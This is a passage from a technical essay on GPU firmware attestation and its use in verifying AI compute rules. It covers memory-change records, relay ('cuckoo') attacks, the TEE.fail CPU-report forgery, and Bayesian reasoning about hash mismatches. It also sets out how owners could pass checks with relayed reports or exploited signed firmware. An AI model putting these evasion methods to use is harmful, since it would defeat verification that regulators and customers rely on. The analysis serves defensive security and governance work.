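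Preventing changes may be more practical than detecting them. A chip could make its firmware's memory read-only until the next reset. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon reject this approach for microcontrollers because it would block remote updates. This objection is weaker for GPUs because the driver supplies much of the firmware again at every start. But making the memory read-only doesn't stop an attacker who misuses existing instructions without changing them.

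### Proving when the code last changed

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon propose a third approach, called RATA, in which hardware records the last change to program memory. The verifier chooses a starting time t₀ and later requests a report at time t₁. Let P(t) be the contents of program memory at time t, and M the approved contents. The scheme must make it practically impossible for a device to obtain approval if:

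P(t) ≠ M for some t between t₀ and t₁

A normal attestation checks only that P(t₁) = M. The stronger condition also covers malware that came and went between two reports.

In the first version of RATA, a small circuit monitors the signals that write to memory. Whenever anything writes to program memory, the circuit stores the current time where software can read it but not change it. The device includes this time in the memory that it authenticates for the verifier. If the contents match M and the last change was before t₀, the memory has held the approved firmware since t₀. Malware can't erase itself undetected, because erasing also writes to program memory and so updates the stored time.

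Many small devices have no trustworthy clock, so the second version stores the verifier's random challenge instead. Suppose the verifier sends challenge 17 at 10:00, the device stores it, and the firmware matches. At 12:00 the verifier sends 52. If nothing has written to program memory since 10:00, the stored value is still 17. If malware arrived at 11:00 and removed itself at 11:30, the hardware has detected a change and replaces 17 with 52. The verifier learns that program memory changed between the two checks, but not exactly when.

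In this version, the device must authenticate each request, or malware could resend the challenge 17 and restore the old value. The verifier must also never reuse a challenge, since a second 17 would make a changed device look unchanged.

Both versions added little logic to the test chip, 1.4% for the clock version and 3.8% for the challenge version, and neither slowed attestation. Attesting 4 kilobytes of memory can become about ten times faster, because a device that has already proved its contents can later authenticate just the 32-byte record of the last change. The researchers also used automated tools to prove that the circuits follow their stated rules.

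The record can also help with a group of devices, where malware might move from one to another just before each check. Suppose GPU A's firmware last changed at 9:00, B's at 11:00 and C's at 10:00, and the verifier sends its requests between 14:00 and 14:05. If all three match, they were all in an approved state from 11:00 to 14:00, so the malware could not have been on any of them during those three hours.

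RATA was designed for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of memory, so the GPUs in that example are hypothetical. Those microcontrollers run code only from program memory, so the hardware has to monitor only one well-defined area. An Nvidia GPU has dozens of small processors, and each would need similar protection for its own code. The record would also have to exclude or account for the writes that load firmware at every start. Caliptra's cumulative record is the nearest equivalent in data-center chips, but it covers firmware updates, not code that an attacker alters in memory.

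RATA also does not cover data memory. If an attacker exploits signed firmware without writing to its code, the hardware records no change, and the verifier receives proof that the approved firmware has been in place all along, even though it has been compromised.

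## Whether the report comes from the GPU in question

An owner of two H100s could run a customer's job on one with modified firmware and have the other, unmodified one answer the verifier. The report would be genuine and new, and every compared hash would match, but it would describe the wrong GPU. This is a relay attack, in which someone passes a verifier's request to another device and returns that device's answer.

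A nonce shows that a report is fresh, but not that it came from the GPU in question. *Attestation with Constrained Relying Party* (2023), a protocol design for small devices such as sensors, lists freshness and binding to a particular device as separate security requirements.

### Why a relayed report passes

Call the GPU that handles the data X and the unmodified one Y. The verifier sends its nonce to the machine that contains X. Software on that machine forwards the nonce to Y, which may be in the next slot or in another country, and returns Y's report and certificates. Every check then succeeds:

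| Check | Why it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Y is a real Nvidia GPU |
| Revocation | Nvidia has no reason to revoke Y's certificate |
| Nonce | Y received the verifier's number moments ago |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | The software that relays the report can also supply Y's versions |
| Signature | Y signed with its own key, and nobody altered the report afterwards |
| Measurements | Y runs approved firmware |

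In the earlier notation, rᵢ is the value reported at index i and Gᵢ is the set of values allowed there. For every index that the verifier compares:

what it needs to know: rᵢ(X) ∈ Gᵢ

what it finds out: rᵢ(Y) ∈ Gᵢ

Unmodified GPUs of the same model and version should return the same hashes, so better reference values wouldn't help distinguish X from Y. The device identity certificate in the certificate chain does differ between them, but the verifier can use that difference only if it already knows which identity belongs to X.

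### The cuckoo attack

The problem is older than GPU attestation. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, described it for PCs with a TPM and named it the cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's PC forwards the verifier's messages to a TPM in the attacker's own computer. The TPM maker's certificate doesn't expose this, because it guarantees only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM.

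Parno traced the attack to a contradiction in the rules that people implicitly use when they trust a TPM. In simplified form, three of them are:

1. If a computer reports that a TPM is inside it, the TPM is inside it.
2. A TPM inside a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
3. A TPM inside a computer that is not physically secure is not trustworthy.

Suppose Alice keeps her PC physically secure, but malware on it falsely reports that the attacker's TPM is inside. Rules 1 and 2 imply that this TPM is trustworthy. But it is in the attacker's computer, so rule 3 implies that it is not. Rule 1 causes the contradiction because it relies on information from the computer Alice is trying to check.

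Disconnecting the PC from the network doesn't solve this. An attacker who owns a TPM may be able to extract its key and give it to the malware, which can then imitate the TPM offline.

Parno proposed replacing rule 1 with better evidence, either a direct hardware connection to the chip or a statement from a trusted person about which chip is in the machine. Parno considered a dedicated hardware port the most secure option, though a hash of the TPM's public key, printed on the case, seemed more practical. Neither was fully satisfactory, because the port needed the whole industry to cooperate and the printed hash relied on users to type a long string correctly.

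### Binding the report to an encrypted session

The encrypted session between the driver and the GPU can serve the same purpose as Parno's direct connection. If an honest driver opens a session with a GPU whose certificate it has checked, and requests the report inside that session, only that GPU has the keys to answer. If the host connected the driver to Y instead of X, it would also have to send the customer's data to Y, which is harmless because Y has approved firmware.

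The session also protects against the GPU being swapped later. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can reassign GPUs between virtual machines, but a substitute GPU would lack the session keys, so it could not decrypt the customer's data.

A verifier on another machine has less evidence of which GPU produced the report. Nothing documented in the report it receives identifies the session, so it has to rely on the driver for that evidence.

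To fix this, the GPU itself would have to add its session number to the nonce. The verifier can't add it, because Y signs any nonce it receives. Suppose the nonce is 31, X's session number is 62, and Y's is 45, and the hash is the toy one used earlier, the remainder after division by 97. If each GPU adds its own number, X hashes 3162 and gets 58, while Y hashes 3145 and gets 41, so the verifier can tell them apart. If the verifier sent 3162 as the nonce, both GPUs would return 58.

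*PRA-TLS* uses a similar idea for protected programs on a CPU. One protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a machine-specific key, and a second must decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another genuine machine, the two programs derive different keys and decryption fails.

Customers face the same problem when they connect to an AI service. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid server identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. It proposes TLSLatch, which ties the evidence to the customer's current connection without changing the application.

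### TEE.fail and the makers' replies

All of this depends on an honest driver, and a remote verifier relies on the CPU's report for evidence that the driver is honest. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker who can forge the CPU's report can also pass Nvidia's attestation with a GPU report from another computer, while the work runs without any hardware protection.

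SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that, according to the researchers, the attack also breaks GPU attestation because Nvidia uses confidential VMs as its trust anchor. The researchers did not need to forge the GPU's report, which was accurate about the GPU that had signed it.

The attack on the CPU required physical access, which the CPU makers replied their products don't promise to protect against. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

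Nvidia appears not to have published a reply. CyberInsider reported that the researchers had also notified Nvidia, and that all the vendors had acknowledged the findings and were evaluating mitigations. AMD's bulletin contradicts the claim that AMD was evaluating mitigations.

In its threat model, Nvidia claims to protect against more physical attacks than its partners Intel and AMD do. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated" physical attacks but include "basic" ones. One of their goals is to prevent devices inserted into PCIe or DDR memory connections from leaking data or code. DDR is the CPU's memory, so Nvidia depends on Intel and AMD for that part of the goal, and both companies exclude attacks that use such devices on memory connections.

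### Binding the GPU to the confidential VM

A verifier that checks the CPU and GPU separately can accept two genuine reports from two different machines. Intel's attestation service collects independent evidence for each, and according to its documentation, the GPU's server can be local or remote. A combined result therefore doesn't by itself show that the two chips are in the same machine.

One way to connect the two reports is to put the GPU's inside the CPU's, as described earlier. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this for computers belonging to many owners. The system combines the Nvidia report with details of the machine and embeds the result in Intel's report, presumably as a hash. But someone who has stolen the CPU's signing key can embed any GPU report they like.

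The same system requires all later attestation requests for a VM to come from the same internet address. This makes it harder to copy the VM's encrypted disk to another site, but an owner who controls the original address could still forward traffic through it.

Two standards for PCIe devices provide a stronger connection. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) defines how a confidential VM accepts a device into its protected area, and Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link between them. Together they come close to the dedicated hardware connection that Parno wanted, since the device that passes the check is also the device at the end of the encrypted link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the scheme.

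These standards don't help a remote verifier if the CPU's report is forged. The verifier would receive a validly signed report of a protected link that didn't exist.

### Lists of permitted GPUs

A verifier can also keep a list of device identities and reject any GPU not on it, even a genuine one. The list serves the same purpose as Parno's printed hash. Someone trustworthy records each GPU's identity certificate when it is installed, and the list needs updating whenever a technician replaces a GPU.

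Nvidia's certificates already make this possible, because each GPU's identity key is unique. Chuang and colleagues suggest a similar list of CPUs, limited to those in places known to be physically secure. They report that several blockchain projects were implementing such lists, location checks or both.

A list of accepted GPUs limits which ones can sign a report, but it doesn't establish which one does the work. If X and Y are both on the list, Y can still supply the report in place of X. The verifier can make this harder by expecting a particular identity from each machine and requesting all the reports at once. Even then, an otherwise idle listed GPU could supply the reports while an unlisted one processed the data.

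### Proof of location

Physical attacks matter less if the machine is in a guarded data center, but an ordinary attestation report contains no evidence of that. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this evidence by combining the CPU's report, which Intel's keys authenticate, with a report from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider.

In the simpler version, for an ordinary cloud VM, the verifier compares the boot measurements in the CPU's report with those from the provider's virtual TPM. A mismatch suggests that they came from different machines. A match is weaker evidence that they came from the same one, because two machines that start the same software can produce the same hashes. Rezabek and colleagues note that the measurement of the virtual firmware is not unique enough for a strong binding.

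The second version is for a customer who rents a whole server and runs their own host software. The server's physical TPM makes the virtual TPM's signing key available only if the server started with the expected host software. The confidential VM then puts a hash of the matching public key in its CPU-signed report. These two steps link the VM to the virtual TPM, and the virtual TPM to a physical machine that the provider has certified.

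Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and proved in a formal model that the design prevents relays under their assumptions. One assumption is that the attacker can't forge the CPU's signature. Someone who had already stolen a signing key from a CPU elsewhere could forge it, which is a reason to combine proof of location with a list of permitted CPUs. The design also covers only the CPU, so the verifier still needs the encrypted session or a protected PCIe link to connect the GPU to that CPU.

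Timing could also provide evidence, since a distant device takes longer to answer. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes proposals to measure the round trip. Parno rejected the idea for TPMs because they took half a second or more to sign, with large variations, and light can circle the earth about four times in half a second. Even if a GPU's signing time varied by only 5 milliseconds, light could travel to a GPU 750 km away and back in that time. A relay to a neighbouring GPU would be even harder to detect, and Nvidia's 580 software series supports several confidential VMs in one server, each with its own GPU.

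*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a program that runs on the GPU and measures small differences in memory speed that vary from chip to chip. It combines this fingerprint with the machine's location on the network. The program measures the GPU it runs on, even if that GPU can't sign reports. But modified firmware might be able to distort the timings, so the method does not replace signed measurements.

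### What operators can use in 2026

| Remedy | What it binds together | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted driver session | The GPU and the driver in the confidential VM | In use on Hopper and Blackwell in confidential mode |
| GPU report inside the CPU report | The GPU's report and the VM that collected it | Part of a decentralized computing system described in July 2026 |
| TDISP and IDE | The GPU, its PCIe link and the VM | Blackwell only, with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver |
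| List of GPU identities | The report and a known chip | Possible with Nvidia's existing certificates |
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The VM and a provider's data center | Prototype, without GPUs |

It is unclear whether TDISP and IDE are available yet. In their August 2025 white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe them in one place as an existing alternative on Blackwell and in another as something for the future.

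Cloud providers also differ in what they attest about location, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. Microsoft's Azure gives each confidential VM a virtual TPM certificate that leads back to Microsoft, which shows that the VM is in Azure. On Google Cloud, the Intel and AMD reports contain no signed statement that the machine is Google's, though a separate Google service for containers issues signed tokens.

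Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which any data-center operator could use to sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU. Its tools had not shipped when the post appeared. A witness-based scheme was already available. It shares the name Proof of Cloud with Rezabek and colleagues' design but is separate from it.

### When the owner is the party being checked

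Nvidia's threat model fits a customer who rents GPUs from a cloud company. The customer might fear a dishonest administrator or a compromised host, but can reasonably expect the company to guard its buildings. Rezabek and colleagues also rely on this, treating the data center as a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation than it could gain by tampering with its own servers.

A regulator checking an AI developer that owns its GPUs can't make that assumption. The developer controls the building, the CPUs, the VM and the driver, and it has a reason to cheat. Under Parno's third rule, its chips are untrustworthy even without considering a relay, because no neutral person has vouched for the physical security of the machines. A location certificate from the developer's own data center wouldn't solve this, because it would also come from the developer.

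Open blockchain networks already have this problem, since anyone can join by presenting a valid attestation and some operators could profit from cheating. Chuang and colleagues criticize the gap between these deployments and the makers' threat models. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, so a company that owns thousands of GPUs could easily afford physical attacks on CPUs.

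Attacks on the GPU chip itself are much harder. Gu and colleagues consider them out of scope partly because opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. That risk would deter someone with one GPU more than someone with 10,000. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each attempt to extract a key had a 2% chance of success and otherwise ruined the GPU. The larger owner could make 100 attempts, with about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success, and ruin at most 1% of the fleet, so a high failure rate is weak protection against a large owner.

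The owner may not need to extract a key, because a spare unmodified GPU can answer the verifier. A regulator could counter this by listing every declared GPU and requiring each to sign within the same few seconds. One unmodified GPU could not then answer for thousands of others, since its identity would appear repeatedly. But the declared GPUs could all answer correctly while undeclared ones did the work. To rule that out, the regulator would need evidence from outside attestation, such as purchase records, or inspectors who record each GPU's identity, seal the servers and look for undeclared GPUs.

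## What a mismatch and a match each show about tampering

A regulator who has listed every declared GPU still has to decide what to conclude when one of them reports a wrong hash. The obvious inference is that the hashes differ, so someone tampered with the firmware. It needs four premises:

1. The report is authentic, and the GPU measured itself correctly.
2. The RIMs contain every value that is legitimate for this GPU.
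3. The hashes differ because someone changed the firmware or a setting.
4. Whoever made the change had no permission to make it.

A valid signature and a fresh nonce make it likely that the report is authentic, but a GPU that has hashed something twice after an incomplete reset still puts a valid signature on the wrong result. The reference values can also be incomplete, as they were for Hopper GPUs with repaired memory. An administrator who leaves a GPU in developer mode has actually changed a setting, but is usually authorized to do so.

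A mismatch shows only that the GPU reported a state that isn't on the approved list. A key server should refuse to release a model to that GPU whatever the cause, but the mismatch alone isn't enough to accuse anyone of tampering.

### Which attackers cause a mismatch

Mismatches are an unrepresentative sample of attacks, because secure boot acts before the verifier receives anything. If someone writes unsigned firmware to the flash, secure boot should block it, and the operator sees a GPU that won't start rather than a wrong hash. An attacker who can defeat the signature checks may also control the code that takes the measurements, in which case the report matches. Mismatches come mainly from attackers who can get altered firmware to run but can't change what the GPU reports about it.

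| What the attacker does | Secure boot | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Writes unsigned firmware to the flash | Blocks it | Usually no report |
| Restores an old signed version | Runs it, unless the maker has blocked it | A match with the old version's RIM |
| Signs altered firmware with a key stolen from the maker | Runs it | A mismatch |
| Bypasses a signature check after honest code has measured the image | Runs it | A mismatch |
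| Switches on developer mode | Doesn't prevent it | A mismatch |
| Takes over the measuring code | Has already failed | A match |
| Exploits signed firmware after start-up | Has already finished | A match, if the hashes date from start-up |
| Modifies the driver in the VM | GPU doesn't check it | A match |

The best reason to measure firmware as well as check its signature is that a signing key can be stolen. Secure boot would accept altered firmware signed with the stolen key because the signature is valid. But the maker never released that firmware, so its hash is not in any reference integrity manifest (RIM) and the measurement will not match, unless the thief can also sign RIMs.

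Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They note that firmware takes part in attesting itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes, but they expect attestation to detect at least the less sophisticated tampering. To detect the rest, they suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part with the first boot stage.

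An operator can't use the number of mismatches as a count of attacks. If attackers learned to take over the measuring code, mismatches would become rarer even as tampering got worse.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of tampering after a mismatch, but it needs three numbers that nobody has published. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone has tampered with 10 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000. Half of those 10 show a mismatch, and so do 0.1% of the others, for innocent reasons:

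| | Mismatch | Match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not tampered with | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 105 | 99,895 | 100,000 |

Let T mean that someone has tampered with a GPU, and M that it shows a mismatch. Then:

P(T | M) = P(M | T) × P(T) / [P(M | T) × P(T) + P(M | not T) × P(not T)]

= 0.5 × 0.0001 / (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 4.8%

Only 5 of the 105 alarms are real, because the odds of tampering were so low to begin with. A mismatch is still strong evidence, since it multiplies those odds by 0.5/0.001, or 500.

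A match is much weaker evidence than a mismatch. Before attestation, the chance that someone had tampered with a given GPU was 1 in 10,000. After a match, it is 5 in 99,895, or about 1 in 20,000, so the match only halves the chance of tampering. The operator can be confident in a matching GPU, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption that tampering is rare.

Now suppose the operator can trace 95% of the false alarms to known causes, such as a documented memory repair. Five false alarms remain alongside the five real ones, so an unexplained mismatch has about a 50% chance of being caused by tampering. Explaining alarms doesn't help the operator find the other five tampered GPUs, because they never raised any.

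If the operator wrongly dismisses one of the five real alarms, the share of remaining alarms that are real falls to 4 in 9, or 44%, and six tampered GPUs go undetected.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Each row below again describes 100,000 GPUs, before anyone has explained any alarms:

| Tampered GPUs | Share of them that mismatch | Share of innocent GPUs that mismatch | Share of alarms that are real | Tampered GPUs that match |
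|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 5 |
| 10 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9 or 10 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 83% | 500 |

The last row might describe a developer with a strong reason to cheat. In that case, a mismatch that would probably be innocent in an ordinary cloud probably indicates tampering, so a regulator and a cloud customer can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from identical reports.

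Repeating the test doesn't help distinguish tampering from an innocent mismatch with a lasting cause. A GPU with repaired memory and an old driver fails every time, so later mismatches add no evidence to the first. If innocent mismatches instead occurred independently on each test, only about 0.1 innocent GPUs would fail twice on average, and a second failure would make tampering about 98% likely.

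### The next test for each kind of failure

The most useful next step is a test whose result would differ between an innocent cause and an attack. The table sets such tests beside the advice in NVIDIA's general troubleshooting guide and NVIDIA's more detailed one for its Python software:

| Failure | Likely causes | Next test | Nvidia's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong nonce | Two confused requests, or a replayed report | Send a new nonce, with no other request running | Try again, with the same driver or another; then report to Nvidia |
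| Bad report signature | Corruption, a software bug, or tampering on the way | Send a new nonce and collect the report with different software | Fetch the report again; then report to Nvidia |
| Missing or invalid RIM | Network fault, unsupported version or damaged file | Download the file over another network and compare it with another customer's copy | Check the connection and use supported versions |
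| Revoked GPU certificate | Stolen key or withdrawn device | Isolate the GPU and ask Nvidia for the reason | Stop using the device and replace it |
| Revoked RIM certificate | Nvidia no longer approves the version | Install an approved version and attest again | Switch to an unrevoked version |
| Different firmware identities in certificate and report | Evidence from two different starts, or corruption | Do a full power cycle and fetch both again | Error code listed without a specific remedy |
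| Index conflict | Error in the reference files | Try another pair of driver and VBIOS versions | The same, and report to Nvidia |
| Mismatch on one GPU | Repair, developer mode, incomplete reset or altered firmware | Compare with identical units, then do a full power cycle | Check for production mode, reset, reload the driver and attest again; then stop using the device |
| Mismatch on many GPUs | Faulty update or RIM, a shared setting, or an altered image sent to all of them | Reinstall a known version from a clean source on one GPU | The same as for one GPU |

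For a mismatch, the order of the tests matters, because some of them destroy evidence. A careful investigator would start by saving the signed report, the certificates, both RIMs and the driver's log, and then proceed as follows:

1. **Request another report with a new nonce.** This rules out a mix-up between requests and shows whether the wrong value is stable. lripoll96 recorded the same wrong hash at index 9 on 19 February and 2 March 2026, which suggests a repeatable cause rather than random corruption.
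2. **Compare identical units.** If every GPU with the same board, VBIOS, driver and settings reports the same unexpected value, the cause is probably something they share. If only one differs, its own history matters more.
3. **Do a full power cycle without changing any software.** If the mismatch disappears, the cause was probably temporary, though that includes malicious code in temporary memory as well as a failed reset.
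4. **Reinstall the same driver version from a clean source.** As described earlier, this helps to distinguish an altered file from a memory repair. If the GPU now passes, the investigator should examine the old copy.
5. **Read the flash with external equipment.** The GPU's own firmware can't falsify this reading because it isn't running. The investigator needs a clean image for the same board, and has to allow for legitimate differences such as serial numbers.
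6. **Send the chip to a laboratory.** This is the only item on the list that can check the boot ROM itself.

Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by working on several copies in parallel, taking each down to a different layer. That works for a back door in the design, which every copy contains, but not for an alteration to a single chip.

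Nvidia's advice on mismatches is good for a customer who wants to protect data, since it takes little effort and ends with the suspect GPU out of use. It is less useful to an investigator. Neither guide mentions saving the evidence before the reset. The general guide also has the user both reset the device and reload the driver before attesting again, so if the GPU then passes, the user doesn't know which step fixed the mismatch.

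The same guide tells users to report a lasting mismatch to the machine's owner. This makes sense for someone renting a GPU from a cloud company, but not for a regulator checking an AI developer, because the owner is then the one suspected of tampering.

### What proposals for AI rules ask of attestation

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would use firmware attestation to check compliance with rules on AI, and they differ in how much they rely on it. Thiergart and colleagues would use it inside an AI lab's cluster. Before exchanging data, accelerators there would authenticate each other without relying on the host. An accelerator that failed authentication would presumably receive no data from the others.

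Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which rival states check each other's AI development. They ask for secure boot that is at least tamper-evident, meaning nobody can undermine or disable it without leaving signs. Unless the chips also resist tampering, inspectors would have to check a random sample of them.

Their design needs approved firmware to be present all the time, not only when someone requests a report. They suggest a hardware counter that increases with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. Software could never lower the count, so an owner who swapped the firmware between two checks would leave a record. They also suggest attestation requests at random times and electricity meters outside the chip.

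They doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Their proposal therefore uses security features built into AI chips as only one of six layers of verification. The others are devices that tap network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

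Evidence from a separate layer can make it much clearer whether a mismatch reflects tampering. Suppose a check of power records flags half of the tampered GPUs in the earlier example and 1% of the untampered ones, and its errors are independent of attestation errors. Among the 105 GPUs with mismatches, it would flag on average 2.5 tampered GPUs and one untampered GPU. About 71% of the GPUs that failed both checks would be tampered, compared with 4.8% of all those that failed attestation.

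Other proposals rely on attestation even less. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that inspectors could add to existing AI hardware. The online version of the draft requires guards, access controls and inspection, and doesn't rely on hardware signing keys or tamper-evident seals alone. A forged or borrowed report would do less damage there, but inspectors would need lasting access to the building.

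*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that these mechanisms may need unusually reliable protection against tampering, because governments and developers could gain economic or military advantages by secretly evading them. It suggests routine audits against a version of FIPS, the US government's security standards, adapted to AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tampering should leave evidence even if the chip can't prevent it, a more modest standard comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification of nuclear material. It rates physical inspection as usable today, but not attestation that could withstand a state with physical access.

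### Inspection or an off-switch

If attestation only detects tampering, someone has to respond when it finds any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes remote attestation as a possible part of tamper-evident chips, and says that such chips help detect violators but that enforcement is also needed.

Baker and colleagues propose increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then investigate the facility or staff concerned, and then demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that some or all computing clusters shut down during the investigation. States could also impose partial penalties, so that nobody could benefit from a long series of violations that were each too ambiguous to punish. This approach suits mismatches well because the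 first or second step should reveal most innocent causes.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. If someone tried to break in, the enclosure would erase the chip's secrets, including the key that signs its reports. It could optionally also disable the chip permanently by blowing many tiny fuses. Physical intrusion would trigger this response, not a wrong hash, and the detection system would be separate from the second processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

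Their design handles old firmware more gently. For example, the second processor could require an update every three months and block the chip until the owner installed it.

The earlier example shows why a mismatch alone would be a poor trigger for permanent disabling. Destroying all 105 GPUs that raised an alarm would include about 100 that had not been tampered with. At $30,000 each, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, losing those 100 would cost $3 million, and five tampered GPUs would still be running. An attacker who could cause mismatches could also use this policy to destroy other people's hardware.

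Expiring licences are a reversible alternative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme in which a GPU falls to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. A regulator could decline to renew the licence of a GPU with an unexplained mismatch and restore it after an inspection. According to the paper, the main objection is political, because many states would not accept another government's power to disable their chips remotely.

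The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required holders of export licences to report promptly if they obtained credible information that someone had tampered with a chip. Huizenga's June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), leaves the duty to a later Commerce Department rule. That rule may require a report when a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including cases with evidence of tampering, but it would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism first.

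The amendment is meant to detect smuggled chips, not modified firmware in general. Detecting modified firmware serves that purpose if the firmware helps verify a chip's location, which is one of the mechanisms the amendment allows. It also allows on-site audits and periodic "attestations", which here are a reliable company's statements that all the chips are accounted for, not signed hashes. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July article on US Senator Banks' website, the Senate's annual defence bill was also expected to include the Chip Security Act.

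Giving operators time to verify a mismatch or repair the device before reporting would spare the department many false alarms, since they could discover that a memory repair or a failed reset had caused the mismatch. It would also let a dishonest owner restore clean firmware before an inspector arrived. The rule could reduce this risk by requiring operators to send the original signed report immediately and the explanation later.

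These responses miss tampered GPUs whose reports match, unless inspectors also check GPUs that have raised no alarm. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 of the matching GPUs at random and always recognize tampering. If the fleet contains five tampered GPUs with matching reports, the inspectors have only about a 5% chance of finding one. If it contains 500, the chance is over 99%. Random inspection is therefore likely to catch an owner who needs thousands of compromised GPUs to break a rule, but it would probably miss just a few.

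### False alarms and secret index meanings

Critics of firmware attestation can point out that operators who see mostly false alarms will learn to ignore them, and that the undocumented GPU indices make this worse.

Nvidia could publish what each GPU measurement index means, as it does for some other products. For the ConnectX-9 network card, Nvidia's table lists index 11 as the hash of the network firmware and index 4 as the hash of settings chosen by the equipment maker. An operator who sees a mismatch at index 4 can check whether someone changed those settings, while a mismatch at index 11 points to the firmware itself. The same information for GPUs would make it much easier to find the causes of mismatches that don't come from tampering.

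The case for keeping the meanings of GPU measurements secret is fairly weak. A maker might argue that publishing them would help attackers find what it doesn't measure. Baker and colleagues recognize this conflict between openness and security, and suggest that outsiders examine some details of a verification system while others stay confidential. But attackers can already download the RIMs and see which indices are inactive, and they can change one setting at a time on a GPU they own to see which measurements change. An operator with a production fleet has much less freedom to experiment.

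### A maker that both signs and judges

Nvidia signs the firmware, certifies the GPU's identity, publishes the reference values, decides which certificates to revoke and runs the verification service. A match therefore gives little assurance to a customer who suspects Nvidia or fears that someone has compromised it.

Using another company's verifier doesn't necessarily change this. Intel describes its attestation service and Nvidia's as two independent verifiers, but by default Intel's relies on Nvidia's for the verdict on the GPU. If Nvidia's service is unavailable during a combined check, Intel's returns no result. Even Intel's local option depends on Nvidia's reference files.

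Independence is therefore a matter of degree:

| What an outside party does itself | Problem it can detect | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the hashes | A wrong verdict from Nvidia's service | The reference values and the chip |
| Checks RIMs against a public log | Special reference values for one customer | That the published values describe safe firmware |
| Reviews the source code and computes the values | A back door in the published firmware | That the chip measures itself honestly |
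| Examines a sample of chips | Hardware that differs from the published design | The chips outside the sample |

A public log would contain every RIM that Nvidia issues, and anyone could combine its entries with the hash-extend rule. In the toy hash used earlier, the remainder after division by 97, entries of 41, 58 and 70 give a final value of 31. If Nvidia showed one customer a log with 59 in place of 58, that customer would get 34. If that customer compared final values with another, they would discover the difference without comparing every file. Matching values would show only that customers had received the same entries, not that 58 was the hash of good firmware.

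*Verifier Governance* (2025), guidance from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, calls the verifier "the ultimate arbiter" of a protected program's identity and security state, and requires tamper-evident records of its policies, keys and decisions. The records must show who approved each policy change and which policy the verifier used for each decision. An auditor could then find out whether someone had quietly set the verifier to ignore a mismatch at index 9 on the day a particular GPU failed. The verifier must produce its decision records on demand but does not have to publish them.

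The consortium also considers a cloud company that verifies its own machines, and suggests a separate verifier, a decentralized one, or close and continuous auditing of the company's own verifier. These remedies deal with a dishonest verifier, but multiple verifiers that use the same incorrect RIM will still give the same incorrect verdict.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states that don't trust the chip's designer create the reference values jointly. The two sides would simulate an approved start-up inside a protected computing environment and record the resulting hashes, so neither would have to reveal private code. Baker and colleagues add that such an environment is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the hardware and software beneath it. If both sides ran the simulation on the same designer's chips, a back door in those chips could falsify both the reference values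 and the reports.
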